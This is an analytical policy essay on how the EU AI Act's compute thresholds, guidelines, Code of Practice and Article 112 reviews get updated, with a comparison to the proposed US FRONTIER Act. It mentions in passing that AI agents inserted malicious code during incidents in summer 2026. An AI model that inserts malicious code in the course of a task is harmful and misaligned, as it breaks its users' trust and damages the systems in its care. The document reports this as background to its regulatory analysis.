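| Evaluations, adversarial testing and failed experiments | No |

The Commission is stricter on synthetic data than Erben and colleagues, who would have excluded the compute used to generate any reusable data. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The Commission agrees with Erben and colleagues on distillation, and the annex to its guidelines excludes the compute used to create the original model from the distilled model's total. DLA Piper had advised clients that this compute must be included.

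These rules can determine which tier a model belongs in. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer released the data to the public, the total under the guidelines would fall to 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, even though the model's capabilities would be the same. Providers may also use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25.

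The Commission has also interpreted what counts as a new model. It treats every version that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as the same model, however much further training the provider adds. The April draft would have treated a version as a separate model if the extra training exceeded a third of the compute threshold for the relevant tier. The difference affects when duties begin. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may still cover a version released now. A company could therefore sell a much more capable version under a new name in 2026 and not yet have to comply. The Commission says it chose this approach for legal certainty and admits that it is hard to draw a good boundary between versions.

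### The one-third rule

The Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a company could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. Under the April draft, the limit for the upper tier was a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* (2025). The final rule therefore allows nearly four times as much compute for modifying this model.

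If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the threshold for the relevant tier. This fallback is linked to the Act, so if the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the fallback for upper-tier models would rise to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP without editing the guidelines.

A company that becomes the provider of a modified upper-tier model takes on the upper-tier duties and must notify the European Commission. Its documentation and copyright duties cover only its own changes. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third compute threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

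The rule is easy to apply but probably misses important changes. DLA Piper has seen institutions quickly make a material difference to what open models could do by fine-tuning them with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicator. The AI Office could therefore treat a modification that used less compute as significant, but a company that had relied on the published figure would have good reason to complain.

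The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience, technology or a court ruling makes it necessary, and it can amend or withdraw them. It does not appear to have revised them since July 2025. It could probably revise them as quickly as it wrote them, but it has no deadline for doing so.

### Revising the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice contains twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice*). A revised Code could make a better method of testing models normal practice without any change to Article 55.

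The European Commission says it will "consider facilitating" formal updates at least every two years, for example when standards emerge or the risks change. That points to a first update around the middle of 2027. The commitment is weak because the Commission could consider an update and decide against it. In February 2026 it was already postponing work on codes.

If there is an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm, the Commission will consider issuing rapid guidance or a rapid update to the Code "agreed upon by the signatories". The companies bound by the update would therefore have to consent to it during a crisis that one of their own models might have caused. If they refused, the Commission could still issue guidance or use its enforcement powers, including restricting or recalling a model.

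Signatories also meet in a taskforce, which the AI Office set up on 2 February 2026 and chairs. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter issue, put the number of signatories at 29 and described the taskforce's purpose as coherent application of the Code. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, members used the fourth meeting, on 17 July, to discuss how risk assessment could draw on information about the real-world use of models as well as tests before release, and how providers should respect copyright opt-outs when collecting data from the web. A shared understanding on such points could change what companies do without any change to the Code's text. It could also suit the companies better than the public, because the companies take part in the discussions and the public does not.

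The Commission could replace the Code with binding rules if the AI Office found the Code inadequate. Article 56(9) lets the Commission adopt common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act in that case, or if no code was ready by 2 August 2025. The rules would apply to every provider, including those that never signed the Code. A committee of national representatives would vote on the draft, and a qualified majority could block it.

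The AI Office and the AI Board found the current Code adequate in August 2025, so the Commission can't use this power now. It could probably do so after a later negative assessment, because the wording doesn't limit the power to the first assessment. Since the Omnibus, the Commission can impose binding rules if a code fails but can't make a successful code binding on companies that refuse to sign.

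The Commission has shown that it can finish an implementing act on general-purpose models. It adopted rules on how it evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may lead to fines, and they entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Those rules cover procedure, whereas common rules under Article 56(9) would have to specify what companies must do about risk, which is much more contentious.

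Formal European standards should eventually replace the Code. Unlike the Code, they would give providers that follow them a presumption of compliance. If the standards bodies are late or produce unsatisfactory standards, the Commission can instead write common specifications by implementing act.

### Do guidelines and codes escape parliamentary scrutiny?

Parliament and the Council can veto a change to the 10^25 threshold, but they have no vote on guidelines or on the Code. Critics can fairly object that this puts substantive changes outside parliamentary control. Between its draft and final guidelines, the Commission raised the compute level at which it expects the lower tier to start tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. Its rule on model versions may let some companies wait until August 2027 to meet duties that would apply at once under a different reading. Article 55 doesn't require outside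 evaluators, but the Code does in most cases.

The Code and the Commission's guidelines are usually described as non-binding. A company can reject the Code and show compliance another way, and it can ask the EU's Court of Justice to overrule the Commission's interpretation. Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons welcomed the draft guidelines partly for this reason, saying that if the Court took a different view, it would simply be "an overruling clarification".

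That reply is legally correct but much weaker in practice. The Commission alone supervises and enforces these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so a provider can't turn to a national regulator with a different view. A company that stays outside the Code should expect to explain how its own measures compare with the Code's, and it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Fines can be up to 3% of global turnover, and following the Code can reduce them. Few companies will risk a fine that large to test whether a guideline is right.

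Guidelines also bind the Commission to some extent. In a 2005 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines unless it gives reasons compatible with the principle of equal treatment. A company that follows the one-third rule therefore has some protection if the Commission later takes a stricter view.

The right to go to court mainly helps companies that think the Commission has gone too far. When the Commission reads the Act narrowly, the companies it exempts have no reason to sue. An organisation that thinks the one-third rule covers too few modified models would struggle to bring a case, because EU courts rarely let private parties challenge non-binding texts. Courts may never examine these lenient interpretations, so parliamentary scrutiny matters most for them.

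The objection has less force against the Code because companies choose to sign it, and independent experts drafted it with input from more than a thousand interested parties. Parliament also has some informal influence. According to its record of the work of its AI Act working group, the group's co-chairs regularly report to committee, and the lead members issued a public reaction to the Code in July 2025. But members can only criticise a code or guideline, while they can stop a delegated act.

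The Commission could answer part of the objection by moving its rules on counting compute into a delegated act under Article 53(5). This would take longer, but Parliament and the Council could then veto the rules. None of the Commission's delegated powers covers the one-third rule or the rule on model versions, so only a new law or a judgment of the Court could settle those with binding force.

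## Scheduled evaluations of the Act and the first annual report

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate different parts of the Act and report to Parliament and the Council on a fixed schedule, unlike the power over the compute threshold, which has no set dates. The annual reviews don't cover general-purpose models, and the Commission published the first review more than nine months late. By then, Parliament and the Council had already agreed to close the only gap the Commission had identified in it.

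### The calendar in Article 112

The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives the full text of the provision, which contains seven separate evaluations.

| First due | What the Commission must evaluate | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Whether to amend the prohibited practices in Article 5 and the high-risk uses in Annex III | Every year |
| 2 August 2028 | The area headings in Annex III, the list of systems with transparency duties, and the system of supervision and governance | Every four years |
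| 2 August 2028 | The AI Office's functioning, powers and resources | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models, and whether binding measures are needed | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk | Every three years |
| 2 August 2029 | The Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it | Every four years |
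| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the Act's first years | No |

Article 5 bans a few practices, such as using AI to recognise employees' emotions at work. Annex III groups the high-risk uses, such as hiring, into eight areas. The yearly check covers these two lists but not Chapter V, which contains the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the duties of model providers.

No full evaluation of those rules is due until 2 August 2029, four years after they began to apply. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be 625 times as large by then as they were in August 2025. If the Commission proposed amendments on the deadline and legislators took the average 20 months, they would sign the new rules around April 2031.

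None of the 2028 reports has to address whether the four upper-tier duties still deal with the right risks, though some will cover related questions. The Commission will have to report on whether the AI Office, which supervises the model providers, has enough powers and staff. Its separate report on the delegated powers, due in the autumn of 2028, should cover the threshold.

The Commission can evaluate Chapter V earlier. Article 112(10) requires it to propose amendments "if necessary", taking account of developments in technology. Like the threshold power, this duty has no deadline.

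Legislators probably chose the two lists for yearly checks because the lists name particular uses, and companies keep inventing new ones. The duties in Chapter V are more general and should last longer, so it is reasonable that they were left out. The same reasoning doesn't fit the threshold, which goes out of date faster than either list. The European Parliament and Council could have added the threshold to the yearly check in the Omnibus, but they amended Articles 111 and 113 without changing Article 112.

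Article 112 requires the yearly checks only until the end of the period for which legislators granted the Commission its delegated powers. If Parliament or the Council blocked renewal of those powers in 2029 to restrain the Commission, it could also end the Commission's duty to check the lists every year.

### What a review obliges anyone to do

The Commission must make each assessment and send its findings to Parliament and the Council, which don't have to reply or vote. If the Commission finds that Annex III needs a new use, it can add one by delegated act, but adding or removing a prohibition in Article 5 requires ordinary legislation. In its first annual review, the Commission promised only to "consider the need" for a legislative proposal if it found a gap in Article 5. The full evaluation in 2029 must come with a proposal "where appropriate", so the Commission will again decide whether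 to make one.

A review can therefore identify a problem without leading to any change in the law. Parliament and the Council can each ask the Commission for a proposal, but they can't make it write one. Under the EU treaties, the Commission must give reasons if it refuses.

The Commission also faces few consequences for missing a deadline. Parliament, the Council or a member state could sue it for failing to act, as Sweden did over hormone-disrupting chemicals. They would first have to call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. A judgment would then usually take more than a year, so suing makes little sense when a report is only months late. Nobody appears to have sued over the first annual review.

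The duty to report still has some value because the Commission must collect evidence and take a position in writing, and legislators can use both to challenge it. National authorities and the AI Board must give the Commission information when it asks. Article 112 also requires the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for assessing risk, which makes it harder for the Commission to report whatever suits it.

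### How the Commission carried out the first review

The European Commission adopted its first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), on 20 May 2026. The report starts with the legal tests for changing each list.

The Act contains no test for adding a prohibition, so the Commission inferred one from the Act's purpose. A new or emerging practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without being covered by Article 5, and other EU laws must also leave a gap. The second condition is hard to meet because some other EU law covers at least part of almost any serious harm. The Commission accepts, however, that such a law may address a harm in a different way and leave part of the risk uncovered.

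Article 7 of the Act sets the test for changing Annex III. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. It must consider factors such as the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it processes and the harm it could do. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce protection overall.

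The Commission then gathered evidence from governments, the public and databases of AI incidents.

It put its questions to governments at four meetings of AI Board subgroups in May and June 2025. Most of the governments present at the meeting on prohibitions saw no need for changes, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of Annex III, and seven confirmed it in writing. Their main reason was that it was too early to tell, which is a good reason to wait but doesn't show that the lists were right. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, and neither the rules for enforcing them nor the high-risk duties applied yet.

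The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 56 from civil-society organisations and seven from universities. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further prohibitions, and around 20% suggested additions to Annex III or questioned its coverage. The European Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the existing lists. But the consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules, so many respondents may have had no view on whether to amend the lists, and skipping the questions is very weak evidence that they supported them.

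For the incidents, the Commission relied mainly on a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The database uses AI to collect reports, largely from the news media. It contained 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, and the Commission sorted all of them into six categories:

- outside the scope of the AI Act;
- likely addressed by the rules on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (about 10%);
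- likely covered by the transparency duties, such as those on labelling deepfakes;
- hypothetical, with no harm so far;
- possibly relevant to the prohibitions;
- possibly relevant to Annex III.

Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or were sufficiently covered by other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The Commission looked more closely at roughly 1,100 incidents, around 30% of the total. About two-thirds of these were relevant to the Act's prohibitions and one-third to Annex III.

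The Commission acknowledges that many incidents happened outside Europe, that the database gives only short summaries, and that nobody has verified all the entries. It therefore mostly avoids exact proportions and writes of a "considerable number" of incidents or a "substantial portion", which makes its conclusions hard to check. It also had no category for incidents that raised questions about Chapter V. It sorted almost 3,800 incidents without recording which ones involved a failure by the provider of a general-purpose model, although this would have taken little extra work.

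### What the Commission left for monitoring

The Commission did not propose any change to Annex III. It marked the following subjects for monitoring or further assessment.

| Subject | Who or what raised it | Why the Commission did not act |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems intended to develop or spread malware | One government | Other EU laws seemed sufficient |
| Therapy chatbots and AI companions | One government and several respondents | Existing rules may address the risks |
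| AI that helps decide on licences, such as for driving or firearms | One government | Little evidence of high risk |
| Emotion recognition in migration and other sensitive settings | Respondents | No evidence that high-risk duties are insufficient |
| Manipulative and addictive design | Respondents | Existing bans and consumer law cover the worst cases |
| Welfare, social housing, tenant screening and more kinds of insurance | Respondents | Guidelines may clarify what Annex III covers |
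| Debt collection | Respondents | More evidence needed on use and harm |
| Critical infrastructure, beyond safety components | Respondents | More evidence needed on use and harm |
| Scams and financial fraud | Respondents and incidents | Depends on how authorities interpret "significant harm" |
| Political disinformation | Incidents | Guidelines and other laws may cover part of it |

Some of these reasons are circular. The Commission declined to ban emotion recognition in migration because it had no evidence that the high-risk duties fail to protect people, but no such evidence could exist because the duties had never applied. The Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, so the yearly checks due in August 2026 and August 2027 will have the same problem. August 2028 is the first deadline by which the Commission could have any experience of how the duties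 work.

Therapy chatbots show another limit of the yearly check. These products offer emotional support but are often sold as wellbeing tools, which can keep them outside the EU's rules on medical devices. The European Commission found that most don't fit any use listed in Annex III, except for some that recognise emotions. The Commission could add them by delegated act only if they fit one of the annex's eight areas, and none clearly covers mental health support. It doesn't have to review the areas themselves until August 2028, and only legislators can add a new one.

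In *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, Smith (2026) considers the treatment of therapy chatbots the most revealing part of the review and writes that such products have caused documented deaths in Europe. If that is right, two more years of monitoring is a long time. The Commission could reply that Article 5 already bans the worst of these chatbots, which cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. But authorities must determine that a particular product meets all the ban's conditions before they can use it, while high-risk duties would require every provider to manage the risks in advance.

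The suggestion about malware came more than a year before AI agents inserted malicious code in the incidents of summer 2026. A ban on systems intended to create malware would probably not have covered those incidents, because the agents' developers did not intend the attacks. The duties in Article 55 fit such failures best, but the yearly check does not cover them.

### A year-old evidence base and a second review already due

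Most of the Commission's evidence was about a year old when it published the review. The incident data ended on 31 May 2025, the last meeting with governments took place on 5 June, and the consultation closed on 18 July.

Parts of the text were also out of date. The European Commission called a policy paper from 12 November 2025 "recently adopted", which suggests it wrote much of the review around the end of that year. It also described the postponement of the high-risk duties as still under negotiation, although Parliament and Council negotiators had agreed on it 13 days earlier.

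The review was due in August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. In March 2026, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to finish in April, but it missed that date too. The Commission had collected evidence only until July 2025, which made sense for a report due in August but much less sense for one published the following May.

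In the review, the Commission acknowledged that its next assessment was due in 2026. As of 5 December 2026, it does not appear to have published one. According to Uuk, member states shared their experience with the prohibited practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November. Two days earlier, the Advisory Forum discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its future work. Both discussions could contribute to a second review, but Uuk doesn't mention one. The Commission promised to publish its findings "once finalised", so it could complete the assessment in December but publish it well into 2027.

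A second review should at least have better evidence on the prohibitions. National authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026, and the Commission said it would coordinate data collection before the next assessment. If the review included incidents up to autumn 2026, it would also cover the AI agents of that summer.

### Where the ban on sexual deepfakes came from

The Commission named one potential gap in the law. Article 5 did not prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had concluded that the existing bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities did not apply, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

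The finding was sensible, but legislators had already acted on it. Public controversy began around the turn of the year, when people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to create such images. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported in January that 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, had asked the Commission for a ban.

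The Commission's position shifted over the following weeks. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen had said it was considering an explicit ban under the AI Act, according to European Newsroom. But in an answer to four members of Parliament, covered in Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, she said existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were already sufficient. Bertuzzi reported that at about the same time the Commission told another member, Sergey Lagodinsky, that the AI Act's current bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. The two answers are compatible because, under the Commission's own test, a practice that Article 5 doesn't cover needs a new ban only if other EU laws also leave a gap. By May the Commission had moved towards thinking that those laws did leave a gap.

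France and Spain proposed amendments in a Council document dated 11 February without waiting for the Commission to decide, according to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*. The final draft of the Council's negotiating position included the ban, which Germany and Slovakia also supported, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. Lawmakers in Parliament reached their own deal on a ban before the Commission finished its review, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

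| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | The period covered by the Commission's incident data ends |
| August 2025 | The first annual review is due |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| 15 January 2026 | MLex reports the call by 57 members of Parliament for a ban |
| 11 February 2026 | France and Spain propose adding a ban to the Omnibus |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its negotiating position, including a ban |
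| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council negotiators agree on the Omnibus |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission publishes its review and names the gap |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by digital rights groups, gives the date of the political agreement. The agreement came 13 days before the Commission published its review, so the published review cannot have prompted the ban. The European Parliament and Council mention in the law's preamble that Article 112 requires regular reviews of Article 5, but they justify the ban by pointing to the spread of these AI systems and don't cite the Commission's findings.

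The work behind the review may have helped the case for a ban a little, because the Commission officially stated in its letter to Lagodinsky that the existing prohibitions were insufficient. But France and Spain had made their proposals a month before Bertuzzi reported the letter.

The review could have mattered much more if the Commission had finished it on time. The incident data showed the problem by May 2025, well before the Grok scandal. A report in August 2025 would have come out three months before the Omnibus proposal, so the Commission could have included a ban in that proposal and consulted the public on its wording. It is less clear whether it would have. Most governments saw no need for new prohibitions in spring 2025 and changed their minds only because of the scandal.

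#### The argument over procedure

EDRi and its partners accept that the harms are severe, but object that legislators bypassed Article 112 and added a rushed ban to a law meant to make technical simplifications. They wanted a proper consultation, particularly with affected communities. They worry that a broad ban could lead companies to remove lawful material, including sexual health information and consensual adult content.

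Article 112 does not make the Commission's review the only route to a new prohibition. Only legislation can add one, so Parliament and the Council would have had to pass an amendment even if they had waited for the review. The review was already six months late when France and Spain acted, and waiting for it would have rewarded the Commission for missing its deadline. The complaint about consultation is stronger, because the Commission had asked the public in 2025 whether the list of prohibitions should change, but nobody had consulted them on the text that legislators wrote in 2026.

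The text addresses some of these concerns. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A company that sells an AI system breaks the law if it intends the system to produce such images or child abuse material. It also breaks the law if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable safety measures to prevent it. A company therefore isn't automatically responsible whenever somebody gets round its safeguards. Someone who uses a system is liable only if they use it to produce such material.

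The second condition matters for chatbots and image generators built on general-purpose models, since many of them could produce such material without safeguards. Under the preamble, safety measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Companies will therefore have to do more as safety techniques improve, even if the law doesn't change, as with the testing duty in Article 55.

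The ban on nudification apps took effect less than ten months after France and Spain proposed it (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Emotion recognition in migration, which EDRi also wants banned, has had no comparable scandal and is still on the Commission's monitoring list.

### How EU review clauses usually perform

In its Special Report 16/2018, the European Court of Auditors examined the Commission's reviews of existing laws. The auditors found the system well managed overall and better than those of most member states. But review clauses often left unclear what the Commission had to produce and when, and some reviews did not adequately explain their methods or the limits of their data. Parliament and the Council seldom responded formally to the results. In a broader review of EU law-making in 2020, the auditors still listed good evaluations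 and access to evidence among the main challenges.

Article 112 is better drafted than many of the clauses the auditors criticised, because it gives dates and subjects for each evaluation. The Commission still did not deliver on time, though it was frank in the first annual review about the limits of its data.

EU data protection law has a similar history. The Commission's first report on the 1995 Data Protection Directive was due in October 2001 and appeared in May 2003. The Commission thought it too early to amend the law, and it did not propose a replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), until 2012. The GDPR requires a report every four years. The Commission published the 2020 and 2024 reports within about two months of their deadlines, and neither came with a proposal to amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed substantial changes to it, in the same package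 as the AI Omnibus. The main push for those changes came from a political campaign to simplify EU rules rather than from the reviews.

Members of the European Parliament make some use of the Commission's evaluations of EU laws. A 2016 study by Zwaan, van Voorst and Mastenbroek of parliamentary questions about these evaluations found that members used them mostly to press for future policies, and less often to hold the Commission to account for how a law had worked. A report can therefore influence a later debate even if nobody formally responds to it.

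Reviews seem to work better when ignoring them has automatic consequences. The EU's first law limiting mobile roaming charges, adopted in 2007, required the Commission to review it by the end of 2008 and was due to expire in June 2010. In September 2008 the Commission proposed extending and broadening the law, and Parliament and the Council adopted the changes in June 2009. The deadline was not the only reason they acted, because limiting roaming charges was popular. But the price caps would have lapsed if legislators had done nothing, whereas the AI Act stays in force unchanged if they ignore a report under Article 112.

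An expiry date would be risky for the AI Act's safety duties, because they would lapse if Parliament and the Council deadlocked over renewing them. A milder version could work for the 10^25 threshold. Legislators could require the Commission to publish a decision each year to change or keep it, with reasons.

The Commission should have enough evidence for a first evaluation of Chapter V by August 2027, two years before Article 112 requires one. There is a reasonable argument for waiting until 2029. In a 2016 agreement on law-making, Parliament, the Council and the Commission accepted that review clauses should leave enough time to implement a law and gather evidence, and in the first annual review, governments and the Commission repeatedly said there was little experience to judge. But the duties of model providers have applied since August 2025, earlier than most of the Act. By August 2027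 the Commission will have two years of notifications and incident reports, and a year of experience with its full enforcement powers.

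## Updating devices in proposed US federal frontier AI laws

The main federal bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would give most of the power to update its rules to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The under secretary could revise the rules for developers' safety frameworks every year, and could also narrow the group of companies the bill covers, but not widen it. The bill would also bar states from regulating the same matters, with no end date. Its sponsors had earlier released a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, under which both the federal duties and the restriction on states would end after three years. Congress has not passed either one.

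### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in a higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
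| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed auditor for ongoing assessment |

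Unlike the state laws' revenue test, the FRONTIER Act's spending test would also cover a well-funded company with few customers, as long as it had more than $50 million in revenue over the period. The lowest tier has no financial test, so it would include a start-up that trained a single model above the compute threshold.

### A compute threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) lets the under secretary raise the 10^26 threshold and the revenue and spending amounts for the two higher tiers by regulation, but not lower them. The omission looks deliberate, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office also mentions only the authority to "increase" them.

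The under secretary would use notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a binding rule. Each threshold has to be at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out the others. The under secretary must take into account:

- advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware;
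- changes in the cost of developing and training models;
- inflation;
- the likely effect on the companies concerned.

At least once every two years, the under secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and its basis on the Commerce Department's website. A new threshold can take effect no earlier than 180 days after publication of the final rule.

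The review is the best part of Section 3(f). The European Commission can leave the EU threshold unchanged for years without explaining itself, while the under secretary would have to give public reasons every two years for leaving the US threshold unchanged. If a review were overdue, someone with standing to sue could ask a court to order it.

But the under secretary could only raise the threshold, even if they weighed all the required factors and concluded that it was too high. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous capability then takes less compute. Most of the other factors favour an increase, since cheaper chips bring smaller companies over the threshold and inflation erodes dollar amounts.

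The EU threshold is meant to follow the most advanced models, while the FRONTIER Act ties its thresholds to catastrophic risk, which it defines by a fixed amount of harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A threshold tied to a fixed amount of harm should generally fall over time. The Commission can move its threshold either way, but the under secretary couldn't lower the US thresholds, even though the bill's own test would often require it.

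The bill has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate a single model. If the under secretary concluded in 2029 that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help somebody make a biological weapon, its developer might still have no duties under the bill, and the under secretary couldn't change that. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it is a "frontier model", meaning one above the compute threshold. (An order against a frontier model would also cover later models that developers trained in substantial part on its outputs.) Raising the threshold would therefore narrow both the emergency power and the reporting duties.

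A literal reading removes the contradiction. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a model below the threshold can't present catastrophic risk in the bill's sense, however dangerous it is. On this reading, the under secretary could only find that the thresholds cover too much. It seems more likely that the drafters started with a power to move the thresholds either way and then restricted it. The 180-day delay also suggests this, because such delays usually give companies time to prepare for new duties, and raising a threshold only removes duties.

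The bill has other minor drafting errors. Section 3(f) cites lettered subsections of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered. It also refers to companies "subject to sections 5 and 6", but Section 6 only explains how the tiers add up. The drafters probably meant Sections 4 and 5. Committee staff could easily fix these errors.

It is less clear whether the under secretary could undo a mistaken increase. US agencies can normally repeal their own rules, so the under secretary could perhaps cancel the increase and return the threshold to 10^26. An affected developer would argue that this lowers the threshold, which the bill doesn't allow.

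### Why the sponsors may want it that way

The sponsors' summary gives no reason for ruling out decreases, but their public statements suggest one. Rep. Obernolte's office says the bill focuses oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models". His co-sponsor Scott Franklin told Ripon Advance that it targets only a "handful of companies". A threshold that can only rise guarantees smaller developers that no official will later extend the law to them by regulation.

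There is a reasonable case for this. Epoch AI forecasts that the threshold will cover many more models every year, even if it stays at 10^26. The drafters may well have thought that the bill was much more likely to cover too many companies than too few, and therefore given the under secretary the power to narrow its coverage.

The restriction also leaves any expansion of the law to Congress. Violations can cost a developer up to $1 million a day, and members of Congress may not want an appointed official to decide which companies face such penalties. The restriction may make the bill easier to defend in court too, because the US Constitution limits how much power Congress can delegate to agencies.

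Still, Congress could protect small companies without a one-way threshold. The spending and revenue tests already keep them out of the two higher tiers, and the lowest tier mainly requires a report with each new model and prompt notice of serious incidents. If members don't trust an official with the power to lower the compute threshold, they could at least require the review every two years to state whether dangerous models fall below it. That would cost companies nothing and show Congress when it needed to act.

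### Yearly reviews of the rules for safety frameworks

The under secretary would have much more freedom over what large developers must do. Section 3(b) requires the under secretary to issue regulations on the minimum content of safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The under secretary must then review the regulations at least once a year and update them as "necessary or appropriate".

A framework explains how a developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights, responds to incidents, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The minimum requirements must address all of these. A developer must implement and comply with its framework as well as publish it, so a new minimum requirement could change how the developer behaves. After the incidents of summer 2026, for example, the under secretary could probably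 have required frameworks to cover how developers isolate AI agents during tests. The European Commission can't change the AI Act's upper-tier duties in this way.

The sponsors' summary calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", and developers would no doubt cite that word in court to challenge an ambitious rule. It is unclear, for instance, whether the under secretary could set the level of risk at which a company must not release a model, or could only require the company to set its own level.

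The yearly review is also weaker than the threshold review in one respect, because the under secretary doesn't have to publish the result. A brief review that left the regulations unchanged would arguably comply.

The first deadline looks optimistic. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the framework rules, the rules on licensing auditors, and the criteria for when a modification to a model or framework is significant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average. The under secretary's office doesn't exist yet, and the bill authorises no money for it beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers. Even if the rules were late, existing large developers would have to publish frameworks within a year of enactment, following the list in the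 bill itself.

The bill also requires companies to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices. This general wording should stay current because those practices will change without anyone amending a regulation.

### Auditors whose methods become obsolete

A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor licensed by the under secretary. The auditor would assess whether the company's measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. The bill doesn't specify which tests to use, so each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods and explains how it will update them as companies change how they develop models.

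Under Section 3(c), the licensing rules must list findings that require the under secretary to revoke a licence. One is that the "evolution of technology" has made the auditor's methods obsolete. Another is that models the auditor verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

This makes testers responsible for staying current, and they are likely to notice first when a benchmark stops being informative. It should also work faster than a rule that lists particular tests. But the under secretary is not required to revoke a licence until after making a finding, and the bill sets no schedule for checking auditors' methods. The expert panels that would advise on licences could raise the problem.

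An under secretary might also be reluctant to make the finding. If only three or four organisations had licences and all used similar tests, declaring those tests obsolete would leave the largest developers without an auditor. The GAO would report every year on how many auditors there are and whether they can meet demand, so Congress would at least know about a shortage. Threatening to revoke licences may do more good than revoking them, especially because licensed auditors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed.

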